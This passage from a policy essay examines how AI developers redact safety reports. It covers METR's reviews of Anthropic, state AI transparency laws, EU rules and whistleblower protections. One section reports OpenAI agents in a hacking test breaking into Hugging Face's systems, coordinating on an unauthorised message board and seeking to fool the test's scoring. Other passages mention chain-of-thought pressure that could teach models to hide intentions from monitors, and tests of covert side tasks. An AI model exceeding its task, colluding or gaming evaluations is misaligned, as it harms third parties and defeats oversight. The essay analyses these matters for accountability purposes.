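The argument for allowing a silent exit is that companies might not have joined otherwise, because METR had no established model for the exercise and was asking for unusual access. If four companies shared information that none of them would have shared on stricter terms, the public is better off with the weaker report. This justifies the option for a pilot project, but the argument weakens each time a company takes part and finds that it did them no harm.

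#### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe agents using an unauthorised message board to plan the attack and to look for ways to fool the test's scoring system.

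OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. Three of its redactions are visible in the report. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI removed both some figures about the amount of data and part of the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. It also allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred.

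The limit on extracts matters most. The investigators were trying to explain why the agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. An agent's exact words are evidence of its reasons, while a paraphrase is partly the investigator's interpretation. Wijk and colleagues handled this well by putting every paraphrase in curly brackets and marking where they weren't sure what the original meant. OpenAI's worry is understandable, because developers can learn from a rival model's reasoning, and a large collection of extracts would reveal more than a few would.

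The redaction of part of the agent's name is stranger, because the agents made up these names themselves and the report prints another agent's full name, including its number. The missing part might reveal something about OpenAI's systems, but readers can't tell from the label "IP". A few more words of explanation could probably have made this clear.

This report also opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from what the text notes. The investigators explain that they worked with OpenAI to find acceptable wording to describe redactions, and that the statement shows whether there were any important redactions they could not agree how to describe. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. By contrast, METR said in its October 2025 review of Anthropic that the company's review had not led it to change its conclusions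 or tone.

### How independent the reviewer is

METR's *Featured Research* page says the organization accepts no payment for assessing risks, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they spent about $400,000 of free credit on the Hugging Face investigation. Such credit is a weaker temptation than a fee because it is useful only for testing the company's own models.

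METR depends on companies much more for access than for money. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says that the need for good working relationships influenced the project's design and smaller decisions, including a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

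Leaving out weak and marginal claims is good editing, but the high bar for contesting redactions is a more serious concern. A company that knows about the bar can remove more than it needs to, as long as no single redaction is important enough to contest. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing it has published suggests they are wrong, but a reviewer can be right about the overall risk and still let a company withhold more than it should.

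The investigators at OpenAI faced a similar difficulty. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and they say that this affected their judgment calls on drafting, editing and redaction. The concern is partly for the public, which would lose whatever later investigations would have found if companies stopped inviting investigators. But the same argument applies to every future review, so a reviewer who always gives way to it will never report anything that a company seriously dislikes.

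Anthropic's policy addresses only part of this problem. It says that a reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Few organisations would fail this test, because it rules out only complete dependence, yet most groups with the right expertise need access to the companies' models.

The written policy gives reviewers more freedom to publish than METR had in practice. The policy restricts reviewers only from disclosing confidential information, whereas in March and May 2026, METR had agreed that Anthropic could veto its reviews altogether. Anthropic did not use the veto, but it did have METR reword one minor criticism that revealed too much about how Opus 4.6's scale and training differed from its predecessor's.

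Even an unused veto gives the reviewer a reason to avoid provoking the company. Anthropic limited the harm by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. This is much better than letting a review be dropped silently, and an honest company loses almost nothing by allowing it. METR says it wants to limit companies' future reviews of its reports to redactions, with no general veto.

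#### METR's own secrecy rules

METR also withholds information, because companies would not trust it otherwise. It sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

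Some of the rules also limit what staff can say about AI companies. Outside official publications, staff should base comments only on public information. They should avoid even confirming that METR lacks access to a model, since repeated denials would reveal which models it can access.

These precautions make sense, but they leave the formal report as almost the only way for METR's private knowledge to reach the public. A METR researcher cannot hint in an interview at a fact that a company removed from the report. Staff who saw a company's private information must also stay silent if the company leaves a project without announcing it.

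METR is less restrictive with its own work. It shares its methods and test tasks more widely inside the organisation and eventually publishes much of this material. This is closer to a designation with an end date than anything in the companies' agreements with METR. The parts of those agreements that METR has described include no date for reconsidering a redaction.

### What a few willing companies can show

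METR has published detailed judgments on redactions in only two risk reports, both from Anthropic, and found the redactions broadly justified in both. Because METR read the redacted text and could have objected, its findings are evidence, though very little, against the idea that AI companies redact whatever they like.

METR did not find any of the five redactions of March 2026 wholly unjustified, but five is a small sample. If they were a random sample of all developers' redactions, and 45% of those were wholly unjustified, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.55^5, or about 5%. The result can therefore rule out very high rates of wholly unjustified redaction, but it is compatible with a rate well above a third.

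The sample is also not random, because Anthropic volunteered, chose the reviewer and knew which passages the reviewer would examine. A company that expects a bad verdict can decline a review or agree to one of a less embarrassing document, so redactions that no outsider has examined could be worse than these. They could also be about as good, if most companies hide the same kinds of training details for the same reasons. Two reports from one company are not enough to tell which is true.

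Even with a cooperative company, an expert reader and advance notice, METR's reviews found inaccurate labels, a passage that Anthropic could have partly published, and a material fact that the public version did not mention until METR asked. These problems did not change METR's view of the risk, but they would have remained if nobody outside the company had read the full text.

In a more useful test, reviewers would choose which redactions to examine from several developers, then publish how many they disputed and how many of those the companies then reversed. METR hopes to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026 and says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

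### Why checking redactions misses omissions

A reviewer who compares the full report with the public one will find everything that Anthropic removed, but not what it left out of both versions. In March 2026, METR said explicitly that it had not reviewed whether each of Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen of its questions should have been in the report. In May, METR noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evaluations, monitoring and survey results, and again did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

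One survey shows what such a review can miss. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. None of them believed it could, according to its sabotage report. Anthropic relied heavily on the answers to argue that the model could not automate AI research.

METR pointed out in March that this overstated the result. According to Anthropic's model report, five people had at first given more worrying answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR wrote that all five had then changed their answers, and worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

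That account was wrong. While working on the May review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered no to the question. Anthropic believed this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR thought an accurate summary would say that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

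METR also saw the survey form, on which the most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 49%, so the answers could not support a claim that the risk was very low.

In March, METR had read all five redacted passages in the sabotage report and found that they made little difference. None of them covered the survey answer missing from the central evidence about the model's abilities, so neither counting the redactions nor reading them would have revealed it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid the answer deliberately, and the company disclosed it when METR looked further.

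The same weakness affects Anthropic's rule for compulsory review. A report counts as significantly redacted only if its *redactions* remove important information. If the company leaves a damaging result out of the original draft, there is nothing to redact, and the report can count as fully open. Under the rule, reviewers also judge whether a report contains enough information, which could expose an omission, but only if they know or guess what else the company has.

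#### Asking for what is not there

Outside reviewers can uncover some omissions by questioning developers privately. In its March review, METR was able to publish several facts it had learned this way. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and the model was probably less capable at this than Anthropic had reported. Although this correction was reassuring about the model, it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

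A more systematic method is to ask the company to confirm that nothing important is missing. For its October 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements to confirm or explain. One was that METR knew about any surprising features that would substantially affect the model's dangerous abilities. Another was that Anthropic had no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of those abilities. To hide a bad result covered by these statements, a company would have to tell METR something false rather than just omit the result, and its employees can see the answers and object.

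METR asked Anthropic for permission to interview employees who had not read the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. It had interviewed only one volunteer by the time of publication. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but a single interview is weak evidence that they were accurate.

The checklist did help METR find one important error. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so training that affects it could teach a model to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

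METR published the checklist's statements but could not publish Anthropic's answers or say which statements the company had confirmed. Some of the detailed explanations probably contained real secrets. A yes or no to most of the statements would reveal far less, and would let later readers hold the company to specific claims. Anthropic itself eventually published information about the pressure on chains of thought in the model report for Claude Haiku 4.5.

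## What AI safety laws let developers withhold

Anthropic can change its own redaction rules, but it must also follow the law, and three US states now require developers to publish safety documents and limit what they may remove. California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the following March. Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

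All three laws cover companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework describing how it manages that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one of a few specified ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

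### One redaction rule in three states

The three laws word their redaction rules almost identically. A developer may remove text from these documents if doing so is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

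On paper, the statutes are stricter than Anthropic's policy, which lets the company redact any confidential business information and counts a contract with a partner as a legal reason to redact. Under the statutes, commercially sensitive information must qualify as a trade secret, and an ordinary contract does not count as a law. SB 53 makes a large exception for federal contracts. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body, so a secrecy clause in such a contract could override a duty to publish.

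The laws require developers to give reasons for redactions but set no minimum for an adequate explanation, which weakens the requirement. Suppose a developer removes a sentence about how much computing power it used in the last stage of training. It could write "trade secret: training details", or that the figure would let rivals estimate its costs. Both explanations describe and justify the redaction, but only the second is specific enough for a reader to dispute.

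The laws differ more in what happens after a developer redacts something:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028, for frameworks and audits |
| Outsiders with an express right to the full text | None | None | The developer's auditor |
| Who can sue for a penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
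| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident reports under public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

### What a developer can leave out without redacting

A developer that redacts a sentence must show that the redaction is necessary, explain it and keep the original text. None of these duties apply if the developer never includes the sentence in the document. Developers can leave out a lot this way because the laws mostly require summaries and general descriptions.

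An earlier version of California's bill would have required a protocol describing a developer's testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The enacted law is less demanding and requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as setting danger thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the removal of testing disclosures among the changes that made the law narrower than SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. New York's wording is slightly stricter because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

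The main limit on omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer runs five tests for biological risk, gets one alarming result and publishes a summary of only the other four, the summary would probably be misleading. But if the developer reports all five results and leaves out how many questions the tests had and how hard its testers tried, each statement may be accurate even though readers can't judge the results. Reed and colleagues found omissions of this second kind in the model reports of 2025, and the ban probably wouldn't cover most of them. All three laws also excuse statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

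Developers can voluntarily take on stricter duties. Each law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and penalises them if they don't, so a promise in a framework to mark every redaction, or to let an outsider check the redactions, would be legally enforceable. Enforceability helps a developer make a credible promise, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

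### Who sees the full version

California gives no outsider an express right to read the unredacted documents. An attorney general who suspected that a developer had hidden too much would have to get the text through general investigative powers or a lawsuit. The five-year retention rule means the text should still exist, but five years is short compared with some past cases. Manufacturers' internal documents on PFAS, for example, took decades to reach the public.

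New York originally went further. The first version of its law required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that legislators dropped the audit, in line with California. The amended text also omits the agencies' right to see unredacted protocols.

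New York's regulator could restore some of this access. The amended law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The right to redact applies when a developer "publishes" a document, so it arguably would not cover a framework sent privately to the office. That reading is untested, and the office does not have to adopt such a requirement. According to Cooley, California's law gives its agency no comparable rulemaking power.

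#### Illinois's auditors

From 2028, every large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Illinois law. It may require the auditor to read the material on the company's premises and take no notes.

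The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that contains the redaction rule, which should include checking whether each redaction was necessary and whether the stated reason was accurate. No other state law gives an outsider this job. Two of the five labels METR examined in March 2026 were wrong or incomplete, so even a quick check by someone who has read the full text could be worthwhile.

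But the auditor has little power to act on what it finds. It must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe material departures from the rules, so it might not mention a few needless redactions. The developer then publishes the report "with appropriate redactions" and sends the state the same redacted copy. If the auditor describes a passage to explain why it was not a trade secret, the developer could claim that the description reveals the secret and redact the description too.

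State officials can ask to see the audit report, but the law again gives them access only to the redacted version. It also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, even though the law gives them no clear right to it.

#### The European Union

The EU's approach gives the regulator much more information and the public rather less. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions in a model report. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, and specifically protects trade secrets and source code.

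The public gets a summarised version only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Developers may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards if published, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. The Code has no equivalent of the American duty to describe each redaction. European readers may therefore know less than Californians about what is missing, but officials in Brussels can compare the summary with the original.

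#### California's new auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing. The first requires a state agency to take steps by January 1, 2028, to select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organizations will report annually to the agency and the legislature. The companion law concerns the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

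Neither law appears to give auditors any say over redactions. The digest of SB 813 mentions no such power, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary. In its analysis of an earlier version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined a covered audit to include checking whether an AI system complies with state law. Under that definition, an auditor might examine redactions made under SB 53, but only if the developer had asked for an audit.

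Auditors may also have to keep their findings confidential. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of a draft from March 2026, lists a ban on unauthorised disclosure of information. A confidentiality rule is reasonable, since companies would not open their files without one. But unless auditors also have a right to publish their disagreements, a developer could ignore an objection to a redaction without readers learning of it.

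### Incident reports

When something goes badly wrong, developers in all three states must report it to the government, but the public cannot get the report through a public-records request. The same applies to the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the state, normally every three months.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the developer has to report it only when it meets every part of this last definition,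 and lawyers could easily disagree about whether it does.

The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that these reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". Both are sound reasons to delay publication. A developer may have to file within days, when its account is still partly guesswork and the flaw is still unfixed. It will also write more frankly if it doesn't expect the report to become public the next week.

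But the exemption covers the whole report and has no end date, even though incident responses end. This is over-designation because it withholds too much information for too long. A better rule would make each report public after the developer fixes the flaw or after a fixed period, with anything still dangerous redacted. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar approach for vulnerabilities.

Instead, the public will get annual reports with anonymised and aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. Because the laws cover so few companies and define incidents so narrowly, a state might have only one or two incidents to aggregate. It would then be hard to write anything useful without identifying the company.

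Officials can share the incident reports with other parts of government. California and Illinois tell them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do, while New York lets the office decide whether to weigh those risks. New York's approach is better for a public health or cybersecurity agency that needs the details quickly, because it gives a cautious official less reason to withhold them.

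### What happens if a redaction is unjustified

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under these laws. A researcher who thinks a developer has withheld too much can complain but cannot start a case. New York and Illinois explicitly rule out a private right to sue.

The laws do not specify a penalty for unnecessary redaction. The attorney general would have to argue that a document with unjustified redactions is not "compliant", and that the developer had therefore failed to publish what the law requires. This reading is sensible, but it seems to treat the whole document as one violation, so twenty unjustified redactions might not bring a larger fine than one. The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company has to follow the redaction rule but faces no fine under these laws for breaking it.

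California's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law counts as "large". If the attorney general had a 5% chance of discovering an unjustified redaction and winning in court, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000, and a developer that cared only about money would keep any secret worth more than that. New York's original maximum of $10 million for a first violation would have raised the expected penalty to $500,000, but amendments cut the maximum to $1 million.

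Companies also care about their reputations, so even an unsuccessful lawsuit could deter them more than these sums suggest. But none of the three laws expressly lets a court order the developer to restore the missing text, so a company could in principle pay the fine and leave the passage blacked out.

California's law has been in force for less than a year and the other two have yet to take full effect, so courts have had little time to decide what "necessary" means. It could mean that no narrower redaction would protect the secret, in which case a developer could not remove a whole page to protect one sentence. But the attorney general could hardly ever win if the developer only had to honestly believe the redaction was needed.

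### Hattingh's two remedies

Hattingh saw most of these problems in September 2025, when the bills were still pending. He objected that the bills let developers redact whatever they considered a trade secret, with no procedure for checking the claim, even if the public version became incomprehensible. He thought the safeguards in some of the bills were weak. Officials outside California could request the unredacted document, but the bills didn't require them to or explain what they could do next. He also doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed trade secret.

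His first remedy is a public-interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to redact information necessary to "reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact that information if publishing it would endanger public safety or national security.

Hattingh gives the example of a new and very efficient safety test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic idea. The enacted laws let the developer remove the whole description. His exception would require the developer to first ask whether readers could judge the model's risk without the description. If they could not, the developer would have to inform them another way or publish the secret.

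The second remedy would let the state contest redactions. Developers would send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would assess them. If the attorney general disagreed with a redaction, the developer could defend it or suggest another way to give readers the information, and would then publish a corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already work roughly like this, and also let members of the public ask for a review.

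A summary or a less precise figure will often be enough, as it was when METR questioned Anthropic's redactions in October 2025. Anthropic had volunteered for that review, but under Hattingh's procedure a company would face the same kind of request without having volunteered.

None of the three states has adopted either remedy. Illinois comes closest to the second, since an auditor there will read the redacted text, but no official can order a change. The final laws in New York and Illinois are weaker in one respect than the bills Hattingh criticised, which let the attorney general request the full safety document.

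Adopting only the first remedy, the exception, would probably change little, because the developer would decide whether the public needed the information and would rarely decide against its own interests. Hattingh accepts that the exception might make no meaningful difference to redactions without some way to enforce it, but for constitutional reasons he still considers it the more important of the two remedies.

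Both remedies would also leave developers free to choose much of what goes into the document, a weakness he partly acknowledges. A company that feared losing a secret could describe its testing more vaguely, leaving no redaction to contest. The remedies would therefore work best alongside a list of required contents, such as the number of test questions and the testing conditions.

### The case for wide redaction rights

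Developers have good reasons to resist giving officials more power over redactions. A published document reaches foreign competitors and criminals as well as researchers, and nobody can withdraw it. State lawyers may also struggle to tell which training details would help a rival. If an official wrongly orders publication, the company bears most of the loss.

Leaks are another concern. If several states held the complete safety files of every leading developer, those files would be an obvious target for spies. California's law limits this risk by restricting access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

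This is a strong argument against sending copies to many offices, but a weaker one against letting officials read the text at all. Illinois already has a compromise for auditors, who may have to read sensitive material at the company and leave without notes. Capitol News Illinois reports that amendments to the bill clarified how to protect proprietary information, among other changes responding to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. Protections that are adequate for private auditors should also be adequate for a few state officials.

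Contesting redactions would also take time, and developers now release models every few months, so a dispute over one report could outlast the public's interest in that model. The state could reduce the delay by checking a small random sample of redactions instead of all of them. Even a slow decision would be useful if it established, for example, that the number of questions in a test is not a trade secret, because developers would have to follow it in every later report.

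### Why a promise of secrecy is hard to withdraw

States may find it harder to demand more openness later. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. Forcing a company to publish a trade secret can destroy the secret's value, so a disclosure law can amount to a taking. Hattingh thinks the outcome of a legal challenge will probably depend on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the information would stay secret.

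The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, some of it under an assurance of confidentiality. A later law allowed the agency to publish such data to protect health or the environment. The Court held that publishing data Monsanto had submitted under the assurance would be a taking of its property. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed, because the government no longer promised secrecy.

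A federal appeals court went further in 2002 in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, striking down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce risks to public health. The state had never promised the companies secrecy. As Hattingh describes the ruling, the court still found that Philip Morris had a reasonable expectation of it, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

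Suppose a developer designs a safety test in 2026 and redacts the description under SB 53. In 2029, California adopts Hattingh's public-interest exception and demands the full text. The developer could argue that it invested in the test relying on the state's assurance in 2026 that it could protect its trade secrets. This resembles Monsanto's stronger claim. If the developer designed another test in 2030, under the new rule, the *Monsanto* decision would help it much less.

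This makes delay harmful, but perhaps less so than Hattingh fears. AI companies replace their models and tests quickly, so within a few years a law that applied only to new information would cover most of the information that matters. The Massachusetts case is more worrying, because it suggests that a long habit of secrecy could protect new information too. The ruling does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, although they could choose to follow it.

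The public-interest exception would force companies to publish real trade secrets, so they could challenge it as an unconstitutional taking of property. A power to contest redactions is much less vulnerable to that challenge. If the attorney general shows that a passage was never a trade secret, publishing it takes no trade-secret property from the company. A real secret that officials read in confidence keeps most of its commercial value.

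States that want the exception could reduce the risk by paying compensation, or by offering a benefit such as legal protection to developers that agree to disclose. They can also avoid promising too much at the start. New York's law includes a warning that the regulator may consider further publication requirements, which should make it harder for developers to claim later that they expected permanent secrecy. SB 53 contains no such warning, so each year of unchallenged redactions in California may strengthen a developer's claim that it was entitled to make them.

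## Challenges by employees and researchers

An attorney general must suspect that a redaction is improper before contesting it, and a blacked-out passage gives little evidence of that. Some of the developer's employees know what was redacted, but whether they can disclose it depends on their contracts and on whether the law protects their jobs.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The agreement also barred signatories from revealing that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent had nothing to criticise or had promised to keep quiet.

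The news site Vox published OpenAI's terms for departing employees on May 17, 2024. Within a week, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not enforce the terms or take back their equity. No court or regulator had ordered this. OpenAI changed course because the terms made it look bad in public, and that kind of pressure is hard to create when the information has not been leaked.

The release let former employees say that they distrusted OpenAI's safety work, but they still could not publish a confidential test result that had caused the distrust. It lifted the non-disparagement clause, which restricts opinions, including those based on public facts. Their confidentiality agreements still barred them from disclosing confidential facts.

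In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

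The signatories asked companies to allow criticism about risks and to create a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns have failed. They accepted that companies have real trade secrets and that employees should first use an internal process if an adequate one exists.

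The request about publication is the most contentious. An employee who sees only one part of a company may misjudge why a passage is secret, and a published passage cannot be made secret again. But if employees can never go public, a company can ignore their internal complaints. Lawmakers have since been much more willing to protect reports to officials than to protect publication.

### What protects employees now

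An employee who objects to secrecy today might rely on California's SB 53 or on a company policy such as Anthropic's. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would add federal protection if it passed.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Pending bill | Voluntary |
| Who has protection | All employees who report lawbreaking; safety staff who report catastrophic dangers | Current and former employees and contractors | Staff |
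| What they can report | Violations of law; a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Possible breaches of the policy |
| Who can receive the report | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and some colleagues | The Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive and, in some cases, a board member |
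| Does a needless redaction count? | Probably, in a document that the law requires | Only if it involves one of the matters above | Clearly only if Anthropic hides the redaction |

#### California

California's SB 53 seems to protect employees who complain that a company has wrongly withheld information, although it does not mention such complaints. Developers may redact only what is "necessary" to protect certain interests, so a needless redaction in a required document breaks the law. Employees may report a violation if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened, even if they cannot prove it. This reading is an inference from two separate parts of the statute, and a court might not accept it.

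Suppose an engineer finds that a passage marked "trade secret" in the full version of a transparency report says only that a biology test crashed halfway through. She can tell the attorney general. If her employer then fires her and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the firing. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can grant temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether leaving her without it would discourage her colleagues from reporting.

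The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a case that SB 53 covers, the company would bear the burden of proof once the employee had shown a connection between the objections and the firing.

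Which employees SB 53 covers depends on what they report. According to LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees can report violations, but only "covered employees" can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that this definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks.

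If the engineer's redacted passage describes a real trade secret that is also essential for judging the model's safety, the redaction may be legal. She could then report the underlying danger only if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes that it meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Many omissions raise a similar problem because they break no law.

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover outside evaluators or contractors, though developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses. Early drafts covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Excluding them does not protect secrets, since a contractor who reports to the attorney general reveals no more than an employee would.

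SB 53 also does not protect the engineer if she takes her complaint to a journalist or to METR. LawAI credits the law with letting employees correct a developer's misleading safety statements for the first time, but only by telling the government. The public cannot obtain a covered employee's report through a public-records request. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary of these reports, without names or trade secrets. An employee could therefore persuade the attorney general that a passage should be public without the public ever learning of the complaint.

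A good argument for sending complaints to officials first is that the information stays secret if an engineer is wrong to object to a redaction. But if she is right, SB 53 gives officials no express power to restore the text. A law could keep the initial complaint private and still require the attorney general to publish a yes-or-no finding on whether the redaction was justified.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and directors and officers see the complaints every quarter, except for complaints about themselves. LawAI noted that good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore be identified and fired, and have no claim under this part of the law.

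The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with $500 million in revenue. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee could deter retaliation better. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, still see an imbalance because the law leaves employees with the greater moral responsibility for saying what the risks are.

#### The federal bill

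The bill in Congress would protect more people, including contractors and former employees. Companies could not use contracts, including exit agreements like OpenAI's, to waive these protections. An employee who won their case would get their job back with double back pay. If the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin explains that employees would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. But the bill requires a reasonable belief, so good faith alone might not be enough.

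The federal measure is weaker than SB 53 against needless secrecy. A redaction that violates California law does not violate federal law, so an employee would usually have to argue that hiding the information was itself a failure to respond to a danger. That argument could succeed if a company had redacted the fact that its biological-weapons filter was failing while customers relied on it. It would probably fail if the company had redacted the number of questions in a test.

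Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but it is still pending.

A separate House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. But Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that the draft would override state rules on AI development for three years. If the override covered SB 53's redaction rule, employees might gain better protection from retaliation but lose the rule that makes a needless redaction reportable, unless the federal law had its own redaction rule.

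#### Anthropic's internal process

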